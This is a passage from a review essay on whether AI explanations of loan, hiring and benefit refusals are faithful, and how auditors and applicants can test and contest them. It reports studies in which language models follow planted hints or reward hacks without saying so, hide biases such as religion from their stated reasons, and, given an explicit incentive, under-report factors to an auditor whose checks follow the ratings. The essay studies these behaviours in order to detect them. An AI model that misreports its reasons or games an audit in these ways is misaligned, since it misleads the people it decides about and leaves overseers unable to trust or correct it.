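Turpin and colleagues used this design in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, and only one of 426 biased outputs mentioned the feature that had biased it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the design to models that write a long chain of thought. It also reports on models trained in settings that contained a reward hack, a shortcut to a high score. Those that learned to use the shortcut mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Guo and colleagues rely on both figures. The cues in such tests are often crude. *On the Generalization of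 Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives two typical examples, a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer C and metadata that lists C as the answer.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) used a similar cue on 100 questions from medical licensing exams, adding a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" when B was wrong.

| Model (all from 2025) | Chose the wrong answer in the hint | Mentioned the hint |
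|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | About half the time |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | Almost never |

A keyword search counted the mentions, so it may have missed subtle ones. Claude's greater openness didn't protect it from the hint.

The same team also asked each model to list up to five reasoning steps, each with the words in the question that it relied on, then blanked out the words for one step at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. The researchers read this as a sign that many steps were rationalisations, but that may be too harsh, because several symptoms often suggest the same diagnosis. A model could use all of them and still give the same answer when one is missing. The researchers also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. However, ChatGPT-5 got 92 of the 100 questions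 right, so its correction rate is based on only eight questions, and accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

A correct answer doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested language models on 150 medical questions and found that explanations for correct answers were often less faithful than explanations for incorrect ones. It judged faithfulness by whether the concepts a model cited had affected its answer. Redundant symptoms could explain part of the difference if the easy questions are the ones with many clues, because each clue might then have little effect on its own.

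A cue can also change how much a model's reasoning affects its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) added a cue suggesting an answer to each of 100 questions. The model switched to the suggested answer in 58 of them, had already given that answer in 37 and kept a different answer in five. The cue sharply reduced the number of reasoning steps that affected the answer, even when the model had given the same answer without the cue.

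Newer models show the same weakness, and it is worse in the setting where agents work. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, most of them released in 2026. Each question invited an opinion, for example on a county's vote about resettling refugees, and the cue revealed which side the user favoured. Sometimes the cue was in the user's message, and sometimes it came back from a tool, as an email or a browsing history would. The researchers measured how often the answer followed the preference without any statement in the chain of thought that the model was tailoring it:

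silent adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that disclose it)

If half the answers follow the cue and 60% of those disclose it, silent adoption is 20%.

All 15 models disclosed less when the cue came from a tool, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also disclosed less when it had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails than when it got a summary. Every model silently adopted the cue more often when it came from a tool, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that difference by at most 7 percentage points. The exact levels are uncertain, because a language model judged the transcripts and a second judge gave higher disclosure rates for every model. The experiment concerned opinions, not decisions about applicants, but a hiring agent gets most of its information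 through tools. That information could include an old email in which a manager says he would rather not employ parents.

### Unstated factors in hiring and lending

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that nobody had planted. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, they gave seven language models, mostly from 2025, three jobs: selecting candidates for interview, approving loans and admitting students. Another language model read a few sample files and proposed factors that might matter. For each factor, the software produced two versions of every file, for example one with a male name and one with a female name. A factor counted as an unstated bias if it met two conditions:

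- the model accepted one version significantly more often than the other;
- the model cited the factor as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where its decision flipped.

Some of the results were:

| Task | What raised the acceptance rate | Model | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Signs of good English | Gemma 3 27B | 4.8 |
| Loans | Formal tone | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 |
| Loans | Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |
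| Hiring | Spanish language ability | QwQ-32B | 4.0 |
| Hiring | Female gender | Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 |
| Admissions | Female gender | QwQ-32B | 6.0 |

Two loan files differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude rejected one applicant, citing a worrying ratio of debt to income, and approved the other, saying that his creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Someone who read only the rejection would have found a sensible reason and a correct number.

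That pair proves little by itself, because a model whose answers vary between runs might have decided the two versions differently anyway. The evidence comes from all 2,500 pairs, where the minority-religion versions received about 92 more approvals than the others, and it concerns the system rather than any one applicant. To learn whether religion affected one applicant's result, an auditor would have to run both versions of his file many times.

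To test their method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise certain factors without admitting it. The method caught 34 of 40 such biases. But it can find only factors that somebody thinks to propose, and a changed name may suggest more than gender. An unstated factor is not always improper, and the researchers leave that judgment to the user. In US lending, a preference by sex or religion would be hard to defend. Shanklin and colleagues note that a 2026 rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B but kept the ban on treating applicants differently. Under that test, a neutral practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results.

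A model's mention of a factor doesn't show whether it used that factor. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' demographics far more often than the other models did, and in loan cases it called them "noted but irrelevant". An auditor still has to test whether demographics affected the decisions.

### When the checks depend on the report

An auditor could also ask the model for numbers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, study a system in which a model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each factor influenced the answer. The auditor checks a rating by replacing the factor several times and counting how often the answer changes. If replacing a candidate's age changes the answer nine times in ten, age has an influence of 0.9. For each factor that the auditor checks, the model gets

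score = −(rating − measured influence)²

The best possible score is zero, but even a truthful rating usually loses a little because a few replacements give only a rough estimate of the influence. With three replacements and a true influence of 0.9, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 3 = 0.03.

Every replacement costs another run of the model, so the auditor can check only some of the factors. She might reasonably concentrate on the ones that the model rates as important:

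chance of checking a factor = number of checks × its rating ÷ sum of all ratings

But then the auditor never checks a factor rated zero. Suppose a hiring model's answer depends on age and experience, each with an influence of 0.9, and the auditor can make only one check. If she checks a factor that the model rated zero, the expected loss is 0.9² + 0.03 = 0.84. The table gives the model's expected score under three audit rules. Under the rule in the last column, she chooses 10% of her checks at random and uses the ratings to choose the rest.

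| What the model reports | Checks follow the ratings | Checks are random | 10% of checks are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth: 0.9 for both | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Age 0, experience 0.9 | −0.03 | −0.44 | −0.07 |
| 0 for both | 0 | −0.84 | −0.08 |

When the ratings determine what gets checked, the model loses nothing by hiding age and even benefits from hiding everything. If some checks are random, the model does best by reporting truthfully, and in this example making 10% of the checks random is enough.

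A 10% random share isn't always enough. If both factors had an influence of 0.5, the measurements would be noisier, and telling the truth would score −0.083, below the −0.033 for hiding both factors. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, the random share would then have to exceed 25%. The auditor could instead make more replacements per check. With ten, telling the truth again scores higher at a 10% share. The theorem compares telling the truth only with hiding everything, but the researchers also tested partial distortions numerically, and none scored higher than the truth at a 10% share.

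Their data came from five models of 2026 (three versions of Qwen and two of DeepSeek) and 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models' ordinary ratings averaged 0.97 on school mathematics, 0.78 on questions about several paragraphs of text, 0.71 on questions involving social stereotypes and 0.46 on yes-or-no questions that need several facts. The researchers then calculated what a perfectly self-interested model would report:

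| Audit rule | Truthful ratings | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Checks follow the ratings | 63.1% | Hides 36.9% of factors |
| The same, with a bonus for each reported factor the auditor checks | 36.5% | Exaggerates 63.1% of factors |
| 10% of checks are random | About 98% | |
| All checks are random | 100% | |

The 63.1% in the first row looks better than it is. It equals the share of factors that the model exaggerates under the bonus, which have no influence. The self-interested model probably rated every factor zero, which happened to be correct for those.

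The five real models behaved this way when the researchers made the incentive explicit. When shown the expected reward for each possible report and told to pick the highest, they nearly always hid the factors under the first rule and told the truth when the checks were random. They adapted much less when the rewards weren't shown. This is only weak evidence that models scheme against auditors, and a deployed model gets no reward from an audit anyway. The incentive matters more for a provider that trains its model on such a score, or that decides what to disclose after learning how the auditor chooses her checks.

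The measured influence can be wrong too. In one question, Helen did badly in a mathematics interview and John did well, and the model had to say who was good at mathematics. It answered "John" and rated the influence of gender as zero, but its answer changed when the researchers altered the gender details, so they count gender as a hidden influence. But if the alteration swapped the two people, the correct answer became "Helen", and the model may have changed its answer for that reason alone. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the results for single factors depend noticeably on how the replacements are worded.

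### Whether language models can meet the rules for credit

Guo and colleagues compared six regulatory frameworks, including those of the EU, the US and the UK, and argue that current methods cannot satisfy the explanation requirements for financial systems based on language models. They describe the present situation as "compliance theater" and call for either fundamental advances or limits on how firms use such models.

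Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They cite the 72% of UK financial firms that use AI and the more than $5 trillion in outstanding US consumer credit for which adverse decisions require explanations. Neither figure shows how many refusals a language model decides. Exact SHAP values are infeasible to compute, but that matters little when estimates are available, and the two planted-cue figures come from older models. Mayne and colleagues' results also show that a model's reasons are often informative.

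But EU and US law both require the reasons that actually applied to the person refused, so accurate refusal letters to other applicants don't help someone whose own letter leaves a reason out. None of the tests above can establish that a model's stated reasons are complete in a single case. The position paper's conclusion therefore seems right for a lender whose language model makes the decision from free text.

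A lender doesn't have to use the model that way, and Guo and colleagues examine hybrid designs as one counterargument. In such a design, the language model could read the employer's letter and enter "4" for years in the job, and the scorecard could use that number to calculate the score. The applicant could then check the model's entry. The model could still introduce bias, for example by counting a career break differently for women and men, but an auditor could test for this by swapping the names on the letters.

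In another design, the language model only writes up the result. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a working anti-money-laundering system in which one model flags suspicious accounts, SHAP attributes the result to features, and a language model turns the numbers into text for analysts who may handle hundreds of alerts a day. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) cautions that such text can be plausible without being faithful to the underlying model. An auditor can at least compare the text with the SHAP values, but those may also mislead.

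Even when a decision follows a readable rule, a language model can explain it badly. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) gave 20 language models the rules, the application and the refusal, and asked them to explain the refusal. The seven sets of rules included those for US food assistance, student aid and public housing. In one case, a family had assets above the limit for public housing and also owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough for a refusal. The model mentioned only the assets. Its explanation was true, but if the family brought its assets under the limit and applied again, it would be refused again because of the home.

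Of the explanations that fully stated at least one true reason for a refusal that had several, 37% cited nothing the person could change to get a different result. The strongest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, avoided this problem in 92% to 99% of such refusals, while the weakest avoided it in 23%. Another language model, acting as a judge, passed nearly every explanation when asked whether the reasons were correct. A strong judge detected the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

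The remedy is much easier here than when a language model makes the decision. The lender's software can run the rule and list in the letter every condition that the applicant fails. If the applicant has a recent bankruptcy as well as a score of 540, the letter should give both. An auditor can produce the same list and compare it with the letter.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also study its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an applicant's file. They might look for a pattern that tracks the applicant's race, suppress it and see whether the decision changes. If it does, they have evidence that race influenced the decision, without relying on what the model writes about its reasons. Arcuschin and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which internal representations of demographic groups caused biases similar to those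 Arcuschin's team found. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related method that measures a model's sensitivity to a human-chosen concept and can reveal a proxy for caste even when the data contain no caste labels.

The same book calls mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a network computes its answers, "immature" and "not yet a compliance instrument". It also warns that attention weights, which determine how much the network draws on each token when it processes another, are not explanations.

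A lender that rents a hosted model can't give an auditor activations it never sees, so the auditor depends on the supplier for them. A search for one pattern can also miss race if the network represents it in some other way, so finding nothing doesn't show that the model ignores race. For now, internal evidence is most useful for deciding what to test, for example which factor to change in the files to see whether the model's decisions change.

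## Whether explanations help people find and challenge wrong decisions

Even with a faithful explanation, the refused applicant still has to work out whether the refusal was wrong and, if it was, persuade the lender to reverse it. An explanation may make her trust the decision more without helping her recognise a mistake.

### How readers respond to explanations

Explanations can help people notice that a model is bad. In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. At first, ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw which parts of each picture LIME identified as the basis for the prediction,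 only three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

The study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so the second look may explain part of the change. The students also had technical training and were judging the classifier as a whole from ten cases, while a loan applicant usually has no such training and sees only their own case.

Even professionals can struggle with these methods. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) describes earlier studies in which lawyers read texts where the passages that had most influenced a model were marked. The lawyers were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, and were unsure how to interpret the markings.

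In a larger experiment, researchers from two Dublin universities asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants learned how the AI worked, others learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. The table gives the average answers on a seven-point scale, from UCD Smurfit School's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*.

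| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Between 61% and 72% of the explanations' effect on trust came from making people feel respected. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, thinks explanations matter partly because they signal that the court takes people's concerns seriously. That has some value in itself, and people who drop a hopeless appeal save time and money. But feeling respected doesn't help people judge whether the ruling was right.

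The results are also averages of what people said they would do in an imagined case. They don't show whether the explanations put off people with good grounds for an appeal or people with none. Suppose a lender refuses 100 people, 20 of them wrongly:

| | Appeals by the 80 rightly refused | Appeals by the 20 wrongly refused | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Explanations that reassure everyone | 36 | 9 | 45 |
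| Explanations that expose mistakes | 29 | 16 | 45 |

Both kinds of explanation reduce appeals from 60 to 45, but only the second kind helps the people the lender treated wrongly. Researchers could distinguish the two in an experiment by including decisions known to be wrong and counting the appeals against them. Without that count, a fall in appeals is poor evidence that a lender's explanations are good, because a false but plausible explanation might reduce appeals just as much.

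### What makes a decision wrong

To say what a successful challenge has to establish, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, start from the decision maker's own aim. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay. A decision is *normatively correct* if it achieves this aim in the case at hand:

approve if she would in fact repay; otherwise refuse

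The lender can't see the future, so it has to decide how much risk to accept. It approves people whose chance of repaying is above some threshold τ. A decision is *epistemically correct* if it follows from the true chance for people with her features:

approve if P(repays, given her true features) > τ; otherwise refuse

In practice, the lender compares τ with the model's estimate, which is calculated from the features on record. Both the estimate and the record may be wrong.

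If the lender's approval threshold τ is a 90% chance of repayment, it should approve an applicant whose true chance is 95%. If she then loses her job and defaults, the approval was epistemically correct but normatively incorrect. Neither term means that a decision was fair, because both definitions take the lender's aims as given.

Freiesleben and colleagues then distinguish four levels of contestability, from the strongest grounds for a challenge to the weakest:

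| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges the person, who would have repaid | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision doesn't follow from her true features | Incorrect feature values; predictive multiplicity |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about some similar case | Counterfactuals or Anchors, combined with a sound intuition |
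| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some similar case | LIME, combined with a sound intuition |

Only the top two levels give the lender a reason to reverse this particular refusal.

### Errors somewhere near the case

People often judge explanations by rules of thumb, for example that similar applicants should get the same decision, or that asking for a bigger loan shouldn't help. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data and found a refused applicant who would have got the loan by asking for 1,382 instead of 1,344. LIME also gave the requested amount a positive weight. They found this applicant by searching all the refusals for the closest counterfactual, and the tree was less accurate than approving everybody (68% against about 70%). Even so, the applicant would seem to have a very strong case for challenging the refusal.

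But perhaps the right decision was to refuse both requests. If the two deserve the same decision and the tree gives them different ones, one of its decisions is wrong, and the counterfactual doesn't show which.

Freiesleben and colleagues make the point with an invented model, which is easy to adapt to refusals. The only feature, x, is the share of her credit limit that an applicant uses, and it happens to equal her true chance of default. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 50%. The model's estimate rises too fast at first and then falls:

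estimate = 2x if x is below 0.5; otherwise 2 − 2x

| Share of limit used (true chance of default) | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 98% | Refuse | Approve |
| 55% | 90% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 60% | 80% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 74% | 52% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 76% | 48% | Approve | Refuse |

An applicant who has used 74% of her credit limit could receive the counterfactual "you would have got the loan if you had used 76% of your limit". She would be right to find this absurd, but the model was correct to refuse her, and its mistake is approving people at 76%.

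For an applicant using 60% of her available credit, LIME would show that using more credit lowers the estimated risk. This contradicts the sound intuition that using more credit raises risk, and the model's estimates for applicants with similar credit use are wrong. But the lender is still right to refuse her and everyone else using between 51% and 69%.

Anchors could return the true rule "the lender refuses everyone who uses between 26% and 74% of their limit". The rule conflicts with the sound intuition that people who use less than half of their limit deserve a loan, and the model does wrongly refuse people at 49%. An applicant at 55% could point to those mistakes, but they wouldn't make her own refusal wrong.

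The intuition that similar applicants should get the same decision can also fail. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of two similar applicants aged 17 and 18, only one of whom can legally take out a loan. Any threshold can separate similar people in this way. On the scorecard, someone with an income of 69 thousand and two years in the job scores 598, and she would get the loan if she earned one thousand more. That counterfactual is very close to her actual case, but it reveals no error, because the threshold has to be set somewhere.

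The argument is about what an explanation proves, but evidence that falls short of proof can still be useful. Freiesleben and colleagues call an error on a similar case a very weak signal, since most models make some such errors. That seems too dismissive of the German case, where one of two nearly identical requests got the wrong decision, and it may well have been the real request rather than the hypothetical one. The strange counterfactual is enough to trigger a review, and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* requires no more than that of a layperson's evidence. It doesn't meet the higher standard for overturning a decision.

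### Incorrect feature values

The refused applicant can meet the higher standard if the lender has her income wrong. Suppose its record says 40, but her payslips show 70. With two years in the job, her correct score is

400 + 2 × 70 + 30 × 2 = 600

which is enough for approval, so the refusal falls. The lender can't defend it without disowning its own scorecard. If her true income were 50, she would score 560, and correcting the record would change nothing.

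She therefore has to prove the true value and show that it changes the decision. With the scorecard, she can do the sum herself. For less readable models, Freiesleben and colleagues propose "what-if" access, which would let people run the model on a limited number of inputs they choose. They argue that the GDPR already entitles people to this, but in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the Court of Justice did not give CK the means to test her explanation.

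Counterfactuals are an unreliable way to find errors in the data behind a decision. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its figure for her debt-to-income ratio is wrong. If the bank told her what ratio she needed, she would see that hers was already low enough and discover the error. But the bank might give her a counterfactual about something else. Similarly, telling an applicant whose income was recorded wrongly that "two more years in your job would have been enough" wouldn't lead her to check her income. The simplest solution is to show people their records and ask whether the records are correct.

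Some features have no single correct value. A self-employed person's monthly income may vary so much that the lender and the applicant can both defend different figures.

### Equally good models that disagree

Even when the facts about an applicant are correct, a refusal may depend on which of several equally good models the lender used. If two models each judge 90 of 100 past applicants correctly but make mistakes on different people, they disagree on 20 of them. The models may differ because of deliberate design choices or something arbitrary, such as the random seed used in training. Such disagreement between equally good models, called predictive multiplicity, lets a provider choose convenient explanations, but it can also help an applicant.

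Suppose the lender trains 20 neural networks on the same data in the same way, changing only the seed. All are about equally accurate. Given the refused applicant's features, 13 refuse her and seven approve her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that

chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about her ≥ the smaller of the two shares

In this case the smaller share is 7 ÷ 20 = 35%. The 13 models that refuse her are wrong if she should be approved, and the seven that approve her are wrong if she should be refused. A lender that picks one of these models at random therefore has at least a 35% chance of picking one that is wrong about her.

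The bound describes the lottery before the lender draws a model, so it isn't the probability that her actual refusal was wrong. It can even be the same in opposite situations:

| Models that approve her | Models that refuse her | Lower bound | Her position if the deployed model refused her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 5% | Nearly every model agrees with the refusal |
| 7 | 13 | 35% | The models are divided |
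| 19 | 1 | 5% | The deployed model is the only one that refuses her |

She has a much better case in the last row than in the first, so she should ask for the full split.

A small sample of models also tends to understate the disagreement. If training produced approvals and refusals equally often, the smaller share among 20 models would average about 41% rather than 50%. Even when all 20 models agree, the decision may be wrong, because they may have learned from the same flawed data.

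The lender must not choose the comparison models after seeing the applicant's case, or it could pick ones that agree with its refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues want the lender to draw the models at random from those its own selection process could have produced. They acknowledge that training and vetting many models could be a heavy burden.

If every model puts her chance of repaying within a point or two of τ, the lender can fairly reply that the disagreement shows only that she is a borderline case. Someone will always be close to the threshold, and approvals just above it would be equally open to doubt. This reply fails when some models put her chance at 60% and others at 98%, because the data then provide little evidence about people like her. The lender seems to owe her at least a human review, although the disagreement alone doesn't show that she would repay.

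### Neglected overruling evidence

A model uses only the features its developers gave it. Suppose 80% of people with a loan applicant's income and time in the job repay, but 95% do if they also have a guarantor, someone who promises to pay if the borrower doesn't. A lender that requires a 90% chance of repayment should refuse her if it knows only her income and time in the job, and approve her once it learns that she has a guarantor. Freiesleben and colleagues call such information overruling evidence. It doesn't show that the model made a mistake with the features it had.

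They argue from the principle that people should use all the evidence available, and support it with a theorem that ideal predictions from more evidence never lead to more wrong decisions, on average, than ideal predictions from less. If every wrong decision counts equally, this holds for a threshold of 50% but can fail for others. Suppose a lender approves applicants who are at least 90% likely to repay, and 94 of 100 similar applicants would repay. The lender approves them all and makes six mistakes. It then learns that 50 of them have guarantors and would all repay, while only 44 of the other 50 (88%) would. It now refuses those other 50 and makes 44 mistakes instead of six.

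The lender is still better off by its own standard. A 90% threshold makes sense if a default costs nine times as much as turning away a good borrower, and on that basis the lender's losses fall from 6 × 9 = 54 to 44. The principle still holds, but adding more evidence can hurt the people who don't have it.

The lender rarely has a model that can take the new evidence into account, so the applicant has to argue that it makes enough of a difference, and the two sides negotiate. She will offer only evidence that helps her, so the lender has to check it, which takes time. Some people have no such evidence to offer. Freiesleben and colleagues mention an applicant who looks certain to default but would later win the lottery and repay. The refusal would be normatively incorrect, but nobody could have shown that at the time.

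### What counterfactuals can open to challenge

Counterfactuals can help people work out what evidence to bring when challenging a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* describes a hypothetical model that rates Yaojun, a vegan, as being at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the rating would have been different if he weren't vegan. The pattern is generally reasonable, because vegan diets often contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder, and his problem is too much iron. The counterfactual lets him see why his diagnosis matters, though it doesn't prove the rating wrong. To make the connection, he needs to know a good deal about nutrition and his own illness.

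Counterfactual explanations can also provide strong evidence of discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have got an interview" may be enough to contest a rejection, even if many other changes would also have led to an interview. Other cases need further evidence. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. He would have needed to know that better test results would have got him an interview, and to show that his illness affected the results and was irrelevant to the work. He had reports from earlier jobs as evidence for the last point.

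Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside. Even if a model correctly predicts that members of some group repay loans less often, refusing a loan on that basis could be unlawful. An applicant who shows that her race changed the outcome doesn't have to prove that she would have repaid. The paper's conclusion that standard explanations can't justify reversing a decision is therefore convincing for prediction errors, but it doesn't extend to discrimination.

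Getting the right counterfactual is difficult. A model might still reject an applicant if the employer changed only her race or only her gender in the model's input, but accept her if it changed both. With three sensitive features, there are seven combinations of features to check, and with ten there are 1,023. The employer has little reason to disclose the combination that would embarrass it.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* proposes that people choose several counterfactuals themselves, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the model. This is close to what-if access, but people could use it to test suspicions as well as to correct their data. Queries would have to be limited, because with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information. Some people might also use what they learn to game the system, which would probably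 be easiest for those who are already well off.

### Explanation or justification

Górski argues that technical explanations alone don't give consumers enough, because they mainly serve developers' needs. A consumer who learns that her income contributed −50 points still doesn't know why the lender considers income relevant or what she could say in reply. He calls complying through technical explanations alone a "regulatory fiction". He wants lenders to add a justification that sets out the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument from these to the decision. Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, likewise argue that affected people need justifications as well as descriptions of how a system works.

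Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a conclusion) and the context of justification (the case for accepting it). People expect a judge to give legal reasons for her decision, not to report which neurons fired while she made it. If she relied on an expert, she can't simply write that the expert had decided. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard.

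A justification can make a refusal easier to contest. If the lender writes that two years in a job suggests an unstable income, the applicant can reply that her contract is permanent. She would be less likely to think of that if she had only a number for "years in job". A lender that has to defend each factor may also find that it has no good argument for one of them, such as a penalty for applying late at night.

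The risk is that the lender writes a good argument for a decision it reached in some other way. Górski separates justification from discovery, which allows reasons that played no part in the decision, whereas EU and US law require the ones that did. He suggests that language models could write justifications, supported by a layer of logical rules, but acknowledges that such models can present false information as fact. The comparison with judges is also limited, because a judge's written reasons can be examined on appeal, while a loan applicant may never get an independent review.

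His best reply is that a perfectly faithful explanation can still leave the applicant with nothing to argue about. That is a good reason to ask for both, as he does, but someone also has to check whether the lender follows the rule it uses to defend itself. Suppose the lender says it refuses anyone with less than three years in a job because such people are too great a risk. If it has approved someone with two years in the job and an income of 70, as the scorecard requires, it isn't applying that rule.

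## What an auditor can reasonably require and how to test it

A lender may justify its refusals by citing a rule it doesn't follow, so somebody has to check. An auditor can start from what bank supervisors and public audit offices ask for, since they have checked models for years. But most of them worry more about a bank losing money than about an applicant getting a false reason.

### What supervisors and standards bodies ask for

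*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, reviews five countries' guidance on model risk. Only a couple of the guidelines mention explainability by name, but most of them still need it, because a bank's directors can't question a model, and its validators can't judge whether it is sound, unless they understand it to some degree. Supervisors also hold riskier models to higher standards, and a model that nobody can explain counts as riskier. The paper notes that, under the guidelines, explanations therefore matter most for the models that are hardest to explain.

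Supervisors accept post-hoc methods, with conditions. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests that an insurer could deploy a complex model if it also uses tools such as Shapley values or LIME and recognises their limits. If the risks are high or the tools too weak, the insurer could consider a simpler model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that one explanation method may not be enough, and that developers might have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one.

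They would also allow waivers for models that fall slightly short of the explainability standard but perform "unambiguously and significantly" better than simpler ones. In return, the bank would frequently test whether the outputs are stable and repeatable, monitor them, and be ready to stop using the model quickly. These safeguards make sense for managing the bank's own risk but do little for an applicant, because even a stable model can come with refusal letters that give false reasons.

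Supervisors disagree about models that banks buy. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a purchased model unfit for purpose if the buyer doesn't fully understand it, while Japan's regulator accepts that validators may have to work with the best available information. The stricter rule would have large effects in other countries, such as the UK, where half of the financial firms that responded to a survey said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

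On 17 April 2026, three US federal agencies replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that older work cites, with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. SR 26-2 accepts "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" as ways to assess a model whose theory is hard to evaluate. Under this guidance, banks can match the rigour of their checks to a model's purpose and to how much of their business depends on the model. They should also understand the design, development data and performance of a model they buy, even if the supplier withholds the code.

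The guidance is not enforceable. The agencies won't criticise a bank for ignoring it, although they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices, and they expect it to matter mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew its handbook on the subject. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, that handbook had called for judging whether a model's explainability suited its use. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", so an auditor testing refusal letters has to rely on credit law.

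SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents, for which the OCC issued a separate framework in November 2026 under the government's new term "Super Intelligence". That framework also creates no new requirements. Examiners may consider whether a bank can explain or trace a system's outputs, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. The law firm Steptoe adds in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) that a one-off validation may not be enough for systems whose behaviour changes with updates or prompts. US regulators have begun asking banks whether they can track and audit their AI agents' decisions, according to unnamed sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

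Public auditors' guides are broader. The US Government Accountability Office's 2021 AI accountability framework gives auditors questions and procedures on governance, data, performance and monitoring. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and outside bodies certify organisations against it. A certificate can show that a lender has a procedure for explaining refusals, but the auditor still has to check whether the explanations are true.

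### How much access the auditor needs

What an auditor can verify depends on what she can get at. Each level below includes the ones above it.

| Access | What she can verify | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only: decisions and letters | Approval rates by group; contradictions between letters and decisions | Nearly everything about why the model decided as it did |
| Free queries: any made-up case | Whether a stated change would have led to approval; whether a stated rule has exceptions | Whether the lender uses this model on the public; rare behaviour that nobody thinks to try |
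| Model and data | Which inputs the model has; whether the explanation software gives the reported result | Which models and explanations the lender tried and dropped |
| Development records | When the lender chose its settings, and from how many alternatives | Whatever the staff never wrote down |

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. Access to its internals lets them search for failures more effectively and interpret the model more thoroughly, while documents, code and data from its development help them see where to look. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg later concluded, similarly, that outsiders often can't verify explanations of individual decisions from decisions alone.

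A hidden rule is easier to find with the model file than by submitting random cases. Suppose a tree ensemble deducts points from applicants who have one particular combination of ten yes-or-no features, including a certain postcode. If every combination is equally common, the rule affects one applicant in 1,024. An auditor would need to submit about 3,070 random cases for a 95% chance of triggering it, and she might not notice when she did. With the model file, she can search for every split that uses postcode.

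A neural network has no explicit list of tests to read, but an auditor with access to the model can use its gradients to find the small input changes that affect a score most. For an ordinary credit model, she should therefore ask for the model itself and a sample of the data. Querying the model is enough to answer a narrower question, such as whether a particular applicant would have got her loan with four years in the job.

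### Inspecting a model that stays secret

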